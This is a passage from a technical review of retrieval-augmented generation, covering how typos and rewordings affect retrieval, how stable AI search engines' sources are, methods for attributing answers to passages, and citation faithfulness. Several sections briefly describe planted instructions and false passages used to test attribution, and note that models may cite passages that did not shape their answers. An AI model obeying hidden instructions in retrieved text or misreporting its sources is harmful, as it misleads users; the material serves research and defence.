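Perçin and colleagues also conclude that sparse retrievers cope better with typos, but their results only weakly support this. With 25% typos on NQ, BM25 lost 19 points of recall and BGE lost 30. However, BM25 started much lower, so its relative loss was larger, at 52% compared with 47% for BGE. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more in both absolute and relative terms. If sparse retrievers do cope better, it could be because BM25 loses only the misspelled word and still matches the others, whereas the unusual tokens of a misspelled word can shift the entire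 embedding. The study did not test either part of this explanation.

Recall also does not detect when one distractor replaces another, although the new one may mislead the model more.

### How the losses combine

Let r be the chance that the search finds the gold passage, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. For questions with one gold passage, overall accuracy is

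r · a + (1 − r) · b

Suppose typos lower the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage from 65% to 50%, roughly what happened to BGE on NQ with 10% typos. The model also has to read the misspelled question, so suppose its accuracy falls from 80% to 78% when it has the right passage and from 30% to 25% when it doesn't. Overall accuracy then falls from 62.5% to 51.5%. The change in search alone would have lowered it to 55%, so the search accounts for 7.5 of the 11 points lost.

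Perçin and colleagues' results with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters fit the assumption that b falls more than a. Typos greatly reduced accuracy when the models had to answer from memory, but accuracy mostly recovered when the prompt included the gold passages.

The researchers correlated changes in the final answers with changes in each part of the system to see which part was responsible. For Llama 3.1 8B with BGE on NQ, the correlation with changes in recall was between 0.27 and 0.40, depending on the edit, while the correlation with changes in the model's answers without a search was at most 0.16. Redundant wording on BioASQ showed the opposite pattern, with 0.05 for recall and 0.35 for the model's answers when it had only gold passages. Developers who see worse answers after such an edit therefore can't assume that the search is at fault. Even the highest of these correlations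 accounts for only 16% of the variation in how individual answers changed.

### Newer retrievers

Many recent dense retrievers are built on large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, using a ranking score that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. On MS MARCO, a set of short web queries, one misspelled keyword lowered Contriever's score by about 42%. Scores fell by only 6 to 12% for three general-purpose retrievers based on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE), and by about 27% for two retrievers trained for questions that require reasoning.

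Replacing a word with a synonym lowered all the retrievers' scores on MS MARCO by 22 to 27%, and paraphrasing lowered them by 13 to 20%. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) also found that synonyms did more damage than paraphrases. But some of the damage comes from bad synonyms. In one example from Li and colleagues, a program changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

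Short queries are probably more vulnerable to small changes because each word makes up more of the text. Paraphrasing lowered retrieval performance by about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, compared with 6 words on MS MARCO.

### Separate tests of questions and documents

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, edited questions and documents separately. They used a language model to write 48,322 questions about reports on finance, economics and policy, and tested nine models on 6,000 of them. Question edits included typos, synonyms, changes in grammar and irrelevant additions. They edited documents by deleting the answer from the gold passage or by translating the passage into another language and back. In a third test, they kept the original question but took the top three passages from three different retrievers.

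The paper defines a robust model as one that always gives the right answer to a question it can answer without any passages. If it doesn't know the answer, it should find it in the passages, or reply "no such info" if they don't contain it. The scores show how often the models met this standard.

| Model | Edited questions | Edited documents | Different retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
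| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

All nine models scored lower with edited documents than with edited questions. But the gold passage stayed in the prompt whenever the researchers edited a question, so the scores for edited questions leave out the effect of a changed search. A typo that removes the gold passage from the search results would do more harm than these scores show.

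The document scores may also be too low. The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the passages and to write "no such info" if the passages were unrelated to the question. If the researchers had deleted the answer from the passage, a model that knew the answer but followed this instruction would count as not robust. The scores also count questions that the model gets wrong in their original form, so a score of 0.645 doesn't mean that edits changed 35% of the answers.

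### When the model writes the searches

In some systems, the model decides whether to search and writes the search queries itself. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had people write two rewordings of each of 600 questions. On one set of questions, rewording changed a 32-billion-parameter model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. This figure seems to count a question if at least one rewording changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewording would be between 27.5% and 55%.

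A system that searches several times can also end up searching for different things, because each query depends on what came before. One question was whether the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* was born earlier. When the model was given a reworded version with a typo, its first two queries were almost the same as for the original. The third was for the director of *Harvest* again instead of the director's year of birth, and the fourth was about a Korean movie. Neither retrieved a supporting passage, while all four original queries did.

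On questions of this kind, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B from 63.4% to 50.6%. The errors were severe, such as "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", so a single typo should lower accuracy less. Jang and colleagues say that changes in wording make the model's queries drift, so the search misses passages and the model answers wrongly, but their evidence for this causal chain is correlational. Query drift correlated strongly with changes in search results (0.75 in magnitude), but missing passages correlated only weakly with lost accuracy (0.20).

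### The sources of AI search engines

Commercial AI search engines also write their own queries. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google's description of its method as "issuing multiple related searches across subtopics and data sources". In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from each of two countries (*Ask Again*, 2026). Perplexity used the same single search query in all 50 runs for 298 of the 400 combinations of prompt and country, while ChatGPT did so for only 2.

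Several groups have measured how much the sources overlap when an engine receives the same question again. They usually use Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten sources with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Besides the two studies above, the table includes *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), which used consumer questions in German; *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026); and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

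| Study | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity | Google's AI results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.32 (AI Mode) |
| Mehri and colleagues | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.85 | – |
| Grossman and colleagues | – | 0.46 | – | 0.66 (AI Overviews) |

The studies disagree about which engine is the most stable. They used different questions, and some compared whole websites while others compared individual pages, which change more easily. The 0.85 figure for Perplexity covers every source it displayed, not only those cited in the answer.

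Low similarity values can also make the change in sources look larger than it is. If two equally long lists have a similarity of 0.35, they share 52% of their sources, so only about half have changed. Schulte and colleagues interpret the same value as a change in roughly 65% of the sources.

Most of this variation doesn't come from changes on the web. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells such measurements, found a similarity of 0.304 between ChatGPT runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between runs on different days. Ai2 Asta, an AI research assistant for scientific literature, repeated its references much more consistently for some questions than for others. When *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) repeated its queries, 21 of 22 references reappeared in one report but only 13 of 38 in another.

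### Cosmetic edits in AI search

The variation between these repeated runs is the baseline for judging the effect of an edit. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic changes to 200 Google queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", replacing "United States" with "U.S.", or adding a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list.

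| Search engine | Same query twice | Before and after a cosmetic edit |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Google results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

For AI Overviews, the edit lowered the overlap by 0.20 beyond the ordinary variation between runs. It made almost no difference for Gemini, because the sources already changed so much without an edit. The comparison is approximate because the repeated runs used a separate sample of 100 queries. Classic search results also changed with the edits, so the effect doesn't require a language model.

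### Different sources and different answers

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews with more similar sources also had more similar text, with a correlation of 0.62. But this correlation is across different queries, and some queries may have both stable sources and stable answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed differences between queries by comparing runs of the same prompt, and the correlation between shared sources and similar answers dropped to between 0.06 and 0.11.

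The prompts asked for lists, and two answers to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time. Perplexity had the most stable sources of the three engines, but its first item changed in 34% of comparisons, more often than ChatGPT's (28%). When two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query, their lists had a rank-biased overlap of 0.82 if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones.

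Stable sources therefore don't guarantee stable answers, but these figures can't show how much a change in the retrieved text matters. Mehri and colleagues point out that an engine writes its source list along with the answer, and that the list leaves out pages the engine retrieved but did not cite.

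## How can one tell which passage shaped an answer?

A retrieved page influenced an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. A search engine's source list does not show which pages had this influence. Researchers call the measurement of such influence context attribution.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why it is useful to trace an answer to the passage behind it. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the search had retrieved a joke from Reddit. To fix such a mistake, someone first has to find the joke among the other retrieved text.

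### Leaving out one passage

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

Here R is the model's answer, Q is the question and C is the full set of passages. The software feeds the model this answer, rather than having it write a new one, and computes how probable that text would have been. If the answer "1791" has a probability of 90% with a passage and 30% without it, the passage scores log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. Scoring 20 passages takes 21 passes through the model, one with the full set and one with each passage removed.

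Leave-one-out fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, and passage C is unrelated. The model answers correctly whenever it has A or B, and never otherwise. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there, and removing C doesn't change it either. Leave-one-out therefore gives all three passages a score of zero, although the model needs at least one of A and B to answer correctly.

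### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, solves this problem. Starting with no passages, one adds them one by one and credits each with the change it causes. A passage's score is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of adding | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
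| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The general formula is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of passages that does not include i. Here n is the number of passages, and v(S) is the value of the result when the prompt contains only the passages in S. In the example, v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it can also be a probability. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

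Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four properties and note that only the Shapley value has all four. The scores add up to the total value, passages that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a passage that never contributes gets zero. If two measures of value are added together, each passage's score under the combined measure is the sum of its scores under the two.

A Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if the passage were removed. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to answer, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The Shapley value gives each one half, as it did for A and B, even though removing one of those had no effect. It is therefore useful to know both scores.

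The main drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. An exact calculation needs the value of every possible set of passages, which means 1,024 sets for 10 passages and more than a million for 20. Researchers therefore usually estimate it from a sample of orderings of the passages.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid testing every set by fitting a simple formula to a few random ones. The method has three steps:

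1. Make 32 versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer for each version, and convert it to log odds.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log odds from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences in one of the paper's examples. Attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the passes can run in parallel.

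To check the scores, one can make new random removals and see whether the formula ranks their effects correctly. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) did this for three models on three sets of texts in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* and found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid in the context an instruction that changed the model's answer, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

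Duplicates are a problem here too, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the case of A, B and C, an ordinary linear fit to the right and wrong answers gives

predicted value = 1/4 + 1/2 · A + 1/2 · B

where A and B are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not. The weights correctly identify both passages. But the formula predicts that removing A would lower the value by one half, when in fact nothing would change. With five copies of the same information, each weight falls to 1/16, while each Shapley value is 1/5. A fit that pushes small weights to zero could then miss all five. One safeguard is to hold back a few of the random removals and test the formula on them, as the paper recommends.

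### AttriBoT and TracLLM

One of AttriBoT's three shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores is to store and reuse the calculations for the text before the removed passage, since that text stays the same. Another is to score whole paragraphs first by removing them, then test individual sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

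The third shortcut is to have a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. An 8-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, all the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out, and 30 times as fast as writing the answer.

These correlations measure how closely AttriBoT reproduces leave-one-out, so AttriBoT has the same problem with duplicates. Testing whole paragraphs helps only if the duplicates are in the same paragraph.

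TracLLM searches for a fixed number of influential texts, K, by repeated halving. Suppose a context has 200 texts and K is 5. The program divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group, and keeps the best five. It then splits each group in half, scores the ten new groups, and keeps the best five again. After six rounds of scoring, five single texts remain. The scores can come from leave-one-out, Shapley values or another method, and the program can combine several methods by taking the highest score for each text.

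Wang and colleagues tested the methods with Llama 3.1 8B on contexts in which they had planted the cause of a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into long documents from MuSiQue. In the other, which used Natural Questions, they added five false passages per question to the collection that the system searched. The table shows what share of the texts each method named had been planted, and how long the method took per question.

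| Method | Planted instructions | Time | False passages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 68% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| ContextCite (500 versions) | 72% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |
| Each text on its own | 94% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| Asking the model to cite | 22% | 2 s | 74% | 1 s |

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts were duplicates or near-duplicates. The much simpler method in the fifth row gives the model one text at a time and checks how probable the wrong answer is. It did as well as TracLLM on the planted instructions and almost as well on the false passages, in about a hundredth of the time. This test suited the simple method because a single planted text was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. The method would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie,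 where neither passage is enough by itself.

A faster calculation can also measure the wrong thing. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for single tokens without rerunning the language model. It finds places in the context where the model's hidden state resembled its state just before it wrote a given token of the answer. The method combines the tokens that follow these places into a prediction of the next token, and gives each a Shapley value for its contribution. These values are exact for that prediction, but the model did not choose its answer that way. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, the scores were poor predictors of the effects of removing text, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.56.

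### When the model already knows the answer

A model's own knowledge acts like a duplicate passage that no one can remove. If the model would have answered "1791" from memory, removing the passage that gives this year has little effect, and the passage gets a low score. An irrelevant passage also gets a low score, so the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

To test this, Trinh and colleagues taught three models with 8 or 32 billion parameters new facts by fine-tuning them on cybersecurity texts. They then compared how four attribution methods ranked the parts of a context before and after fine-tuning. The rankings had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

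The paper treats this change as a failure, on the grounds that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model knows. But under the counterfactual definition of influence, the score should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. The low overlap also doesn't show how much of the change came from the new knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated texts and measuring the overlap again would give a baseline.

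In a second test, each question came with three segments from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the model had not seen. The researchers used the attribution scores to guess which were which. Their best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the scores can't be used to tell whether a passage repeats something from the training data. The result is weaker evidence about what the model used, because a model can fail to learn a text it was trained on.

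In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) separate influence from evidence more explicitly. They studied models that choose among fixed options without writing any text, and looked for the parts of a document that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. Their method applies a small linear formula, trained on leave-one-out scores, to the model's attention weights to predict which parts matter. It adds 2 to 7% to the running time.

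In one experiment, the model had to decide whether an answer proposed in the question was correct. The proposed answer was the right number, a wrong number or the letter x. When it was a wrong number or an x, leave-one-out found the marked evidence much less often, with drops of 60% or more in some cases. The attention-based method's results hardly changed.

The attention-based method is clearly better for finding evidence, but the leave-one-out scores may still measure influence correctly. A model can reject "x" as an amount of money without reading the financial report, so removing the relevant line may have no effect. The attention-based method's steady results suggest that it finds text relevant to the question, whether or not that text changed the decision.

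### Estimating all the scores at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method fades passages out instead of deleting them, giving each a weight w between 0 (fully visible to the model's attention heads) and 1 (completely hidden). The function φ(w) is the log probability of the original answer at these weights.

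A Taylor series describes this function near the full prompt. Its first-order terms give the effect of fading each passage slightly, its second-order terms cover pairs of passages as well as the curvature for each single passage, and so on. Let T_r stand for all the coefficients of order r. The method assumes that φ is stable, which means that

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and r ≥ 1

The norm ‖T_r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and α(B) is a number that must not grow with the length of the context. For B = 4, for example, the limit on the coefficients must shrink by a factor of four with each order. Informally, interactions among many passages must be weak.

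If this holds, the method estimates all the leave-one-out scores with an error of about ε, with a probability of 99%. It does so by fading the passages in random combinations and calculating how the slopes of φ change. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and does not depend on the number of passages. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. Each evaluation costs more than an ordinary pass, because it also computes higher derivatives.

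The researchers acknowledge that the experimental evidence is very limited so far. They tested one prompt with 12 short passages on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One passage stated outright that a coating turns blue when heated. They measured that passage's effect directly and kept it in the prompt while estimating the effects of the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability.

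They did not test a fragile answer, one with a close competitor, but a simple case shows what to expect. Suppose that the answer has one competitor, that the logit gap between them is g, and that hiding a passage lowers the gap by c in proportion to its weight. Then

φ(w) = −log(1 + exp(−(g − cw)))

The Taylor series for this function converges up to full removal, at w = 1, only if c is less than √(g² + π²). This limit is about 3.1 when the two answers are tied and about 10.5 when the gap is 10. A near tie reduces the range in which the method can work, but passages with small effects stay well within it. The guarantee has tighter limits because it requires the coefficients to shrink faster than convergence does.

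The method does not apply to flips in the same way, because an answer that jumps from one word to another has no useful Taylor series at the jump. Predicting a flip from the estimated probabilities also requires a very small error when the gap is small, and reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations.

### What near ties do to the scores

When two answers are nearly tied, counting flips may make several passages look influential even though each had only a tiny effect. Using probabilities avoids this, but the choice of scale matters. The table compares two passages, again with one competing answer.

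| | Passage in a near tie | Passage behind a confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap with the passage | 0.05 | 8 |
| Logit gap without it | −0.05 | 4 |
| Does the answer flip? | Yes | No |
| Drop in log probability | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Drop in log odds | 0.1 | 4 |

The second passage shifted the gap 40 times as much as the first, and the log odds, which ContextCite uses, reflect this. The log probability, which AttriBoT uses, hardly changes while an answer remains almost certain, so it gives the first passage the higher score. None of the three measures is simply wrong. The first passage did decide which answer the user received, but many other small changes to the prompt could have done the same.

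Rounding limits how small an effect one can detect. Liu and colleagues found small differences between AttriBoT's scores with and without stored calculations, although the two should be mathematically identical. A score as small as those differences is therefore not evidence that a passage influenced the answer.

A passage can change the wording of a long answer without changing its conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore let the user select one statement and measure only its probability, given the text before it. This can hide a passage's indirect influence. If the answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the passage with his year of birth has little effect on the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence already gives the year.

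### Separating a passage's content from its other effects

Besides removing its content, deleting a passage shortens the prompt, moves the later passages to new positions, and may change the numbering or leave a stray separator. Each of these changes can affect an answer by itself. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

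If the answer changes when a passage is deleted, that is therefore not enough to show that the passage's content mattered. The following controls would strengthen that conclusion.

| Control | Problem it addresses | Existing use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare probabilities as well as answers | Tiny effects that flip a near tie | ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and the sketching method |
| Hide the passage but keep all positions | Later passages moving up | The sketching method |
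| Run the identical prompt several times | Variation with no change in the prompt | Paruchuri and colleagues, in their test of passage order |
| Replace the passage with neutral text of the same length | Changes in length, position and format | Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders but use deletion |
| Make trivial edits to the same passage | Sensitivity to its format or wording | Yang and colleagues, in their test of formats |
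| Repeat the test with the passages in several orders | An effect limited to one position | Zhang and colleagues, in their test of 120 orders |

The first two controls are part of published attribution methods. Using the other four for attribution is an inference from research on noise, format and order, and no study has yet shown how much the full set would improve the results. Varying the order in which the Shapley calculation adds passages to a set does not replace the last control, because the passages can keep the same relative positions in the prompt throughout.

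Suppose that deleting a passage lowers the log odds of the answer by 0.4, and replacing it with neutral text lowers them by 0.3. If trivial edits, such as changing the passage from plain text to HTML or shuffling its sentences, also move the log odds by about 0.3, there is no good evidence that the passage's content mattered. If deletion and replacement instead lower the log odds by about 5, and the trivial edits still move them by only 0.3, the content almost certainly did matter.

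Neutral text is hard to find because even an unrelated sentence can shift the logits, as Kukreja and colleagues found. When the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, an off-topic replacement can also make the model abstain, which would look like a strong effect of the original passage. Trying several replacements and comparing the results is safer.

Full testing takes too much computation to run on every answer. Testing 20 passages with three replacement texts and five trivial edits each, in four orders, would take 20 × (3 + 5) × 4 = 640 passes, not counting repeated runs. A developer could first use a less computationally demanding method to find the few passages with high scores, then apply the controls only to those. The first stage might miss a duplicated passage, so near-identical passages should be removed together.

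### What citations show

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, which requires almost no extra work. But a citation normally means that the source supports a statement, not that it influenced the answer.

| | The passage shaped the answer | The passage did not shape the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model read the fact there | The model knew the fact already or took it from another passage |
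| It does not support the answer | The model misread it, or followed an instruction hidden in it | The passage is irrelevant |

A reader who checks a citation can tell only whether the passage supports the answer, which separates the top row from the bottom. A passage at the top right can be cited correctly even though it had no effect on the answer. A passage at the bottom left, which did affect the answer, may not be cited because nothing in it supports the answer. The joke about glue is a borderline case. It supported the suggestion to put glue in the sauce, so citing it would have been correct and would have helped the reader notice the mistake.

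In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited passage both supports the statement and helped cause it. They suspected that models often answer from memory and then look for a passage that contains the right words. To test this, they used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations.

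They had the model answer questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved passages. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, which then contained the phrase but no information about it. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for the same phrase.

| Document with the added phrase | Cited for that phrase |
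|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that is a share of the altered documents, not of the model's ordinary citations. It also covers only the cases in which the model used the same phrase in its second answer, which happened 63 to 70% of the time. In the other cases the phrase changed, but we can't tell how often the edit was the reason without knowing how often the phrase would have changed anyway.

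The result for random documents is the clearest sign that the model sometimes matches words. The other two results are harder to interpret, because a document on the right topic that also contains the right phrase can look like real support. The added phrase may also have influenced the second answer. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the cited document and measure the change in probability. They acknowledge that their test assumes the added text did not alter how the model reached its answer.

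Wang and colleagues found the opposite error. When five copies of a planted instruction had caused a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B cited mostly other texts and only 17% of the planted ones. In a sense this is correct, since an instruction to write a certain answer is not evidence for that answer. But a person who relies on the citations would probably miss the cause.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer models may cite more accurately. Better citations would still not reveal influence unless the model could identify which passages had affected it. There is reason to doubt that models can do this, because Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes label a passage irrelevant even when it shortened their reasoning.

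Knowing both which passages influenced a statement and whether they support it is more useful than knowing either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took the sentences that had most influenced a statement and asked the model whether those sentences supported it. The model's replies predicted whether answers were correct considerably better than its replies to the same question about the whole context. A statement that depends heavily on a passage that does not support it is worth checking.

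### Paying sources for their contribution

AI search engines answer questions directly, so fewer people visit the pages the answers draw on. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate from September 2025 that people clicked on ordinary search results 62% less often when an AI Overview was present. They propose paying each source according to its contribution.

Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model divide the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is

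v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max over i in S of vᵢⱼ

where wⱼ is the importance of point j and vᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives it. Only the best source for each point counts, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose that an answer has one key point, and sources A, B and C support it with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. A and B both provide support up to 0.6, so they share that part and get 0.3 each. Only A provides the remaining 0.3. A therefore gets 0.6, B gets 0.3 and C gets nothing.

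On MuSiQue questions, the sources MaxShapley selected had a Jaccard similarity of 0.88 with the sources people marked as relevant. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that an exact Shapley calculation with repeated answers would need.

MaxShapley measures how well a source supports an answer, not how much it influenced the answer, because it never reruns the search engine's model with a source removed. A source can therefore earn money for a fact that the model had already learned. This is arguably an advantage for payments, because a system that paid for influence would reward a website for hiding instructions in its pages and would pay little for accurate information that a model had already learned from the same publisher.

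Leave-one-out would be a poor basis for payment in any case. If two newspapers report the same fact, neither would earn anything, because removing one report leaves the other to support the answer. Payment by Shapley value would give each newspaper half, but a newspaper could then earn more by copying its own report. If one of them published a second copy under another name, there would be three equal sources, and that newspaper would get two thirds. A payment system would have to detect such copies before dividing the money.

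Unstable scores would affect small publishers most, because their payments are averaged over fewer answers. Repeating a query can replace about half of the sources, and a passage's score may change with its format. Suppose a source earns an average of 0.20 cents per answer, with a standard deviation of 0.30 cents from this random variation. Over 10,000 independent answers, the typical error in its average payment is 0.30 / √10,000 = 0.003 cents, or 1.5% of the correct amount. Over 25 answers, it is 0.06 cents, or 30%.

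Averaging does not remove a systematic bias. If the scoring model rates a fact lower in a table than in a sentence, a website full of tables will be underpaid for every answer. Publishers would soon learn which formats pay best and rewrite their pages to match, even if readers gained nothing. Before using such scores to set payments, a company should therefore make trivial edits to the same sources and check that the amounts stay nearly the same.

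## What makes answers steadier?

Each remedy holds only one part of the process constant. Token healing and 32-bit numbers, for example, don't make a model answer two wordings of the same question in the same way. Other remedies deal with the wording, the choice of passages or their order.

| Remedy | What it holds constant | Cost | What can still change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token healing and exact methods | How the end of the prompt continues | Little extra computation | Edits elsewhere in the prompt |
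| 32-bit numbers or a fixed order of additions | The arithmetic for an identical prompt | Up to about twice the time | Any edit to the prompt |
| Training on many wordings | Part of the response to rewording | A training run | Badly written or unfamiliar prompts |
| Passage selection | Nothing exactly, but fewer distractors reach the model | A small extra model | A passage that crosses the cut-off |
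| Order-independent attention | The output when passages trade places | Retraining, or up to 8 times the running time | Wording, format and the choice of passages |
| One answer per passage, then combined | The output when passages trade places | One call per passage | The same, and facts spread over two passages get lost |
| Voting | Nothing exactly, but rare answers drop out | One call per vote | Close votes |

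### Training on many wordings

Stable-RAG and SURE trained models to cope with changes in the order and format of passages. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), tried to do the same for changes in the wording of the task. Sadrieh trained four open-weight models on 48 sets of questions, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 other sets, so both the tasks and the templates were new to the models.

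Each answer got a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the reference answer. Sadrieh then computed the variance of each question's scores across templates, much as Romanou and colleagues did, but averaged these variances only over the questions that a model could answer under at least one template.

Choosing the best template would not remove most of the variation. Suppose template A works only for question 1 and template B only for question 2. Each question has a large gap between its best and worst template, but both templates average 50%. In the thesis, 54% of the gap for single questions disappeared when Sadrieh compared the templates' averages instead. Some of this may reflect guesswork, since this figure would be close to 100% for a model that guessed at random.

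A gradient determines whether training raises or lowers each parameter. When a batch contains the same questions in several templates, each template has its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them. In the smallest Llama model, at least two templates' gradients had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. That is less than the 94% (1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵) expected if five templates' gradients had random signs.

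Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, find the direction with the larger total pull.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If three templates have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for a parameter, their average is 0.2, while Prompt-TIES gives 0.4. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on all the templates in random order.

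| Model | Score, ordinary | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, ordinary | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

For the two small models, the variance fell by about half, while scores fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points. If each answer were either right or wrong, the chance that two templates disagree would be twice the variance, and would have dropped from 23–25% to 11–13%. The larger models gained little or nothing. Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices, and suspects that gradients for such matrices do not merge well. Model size mattered far more than the training method.

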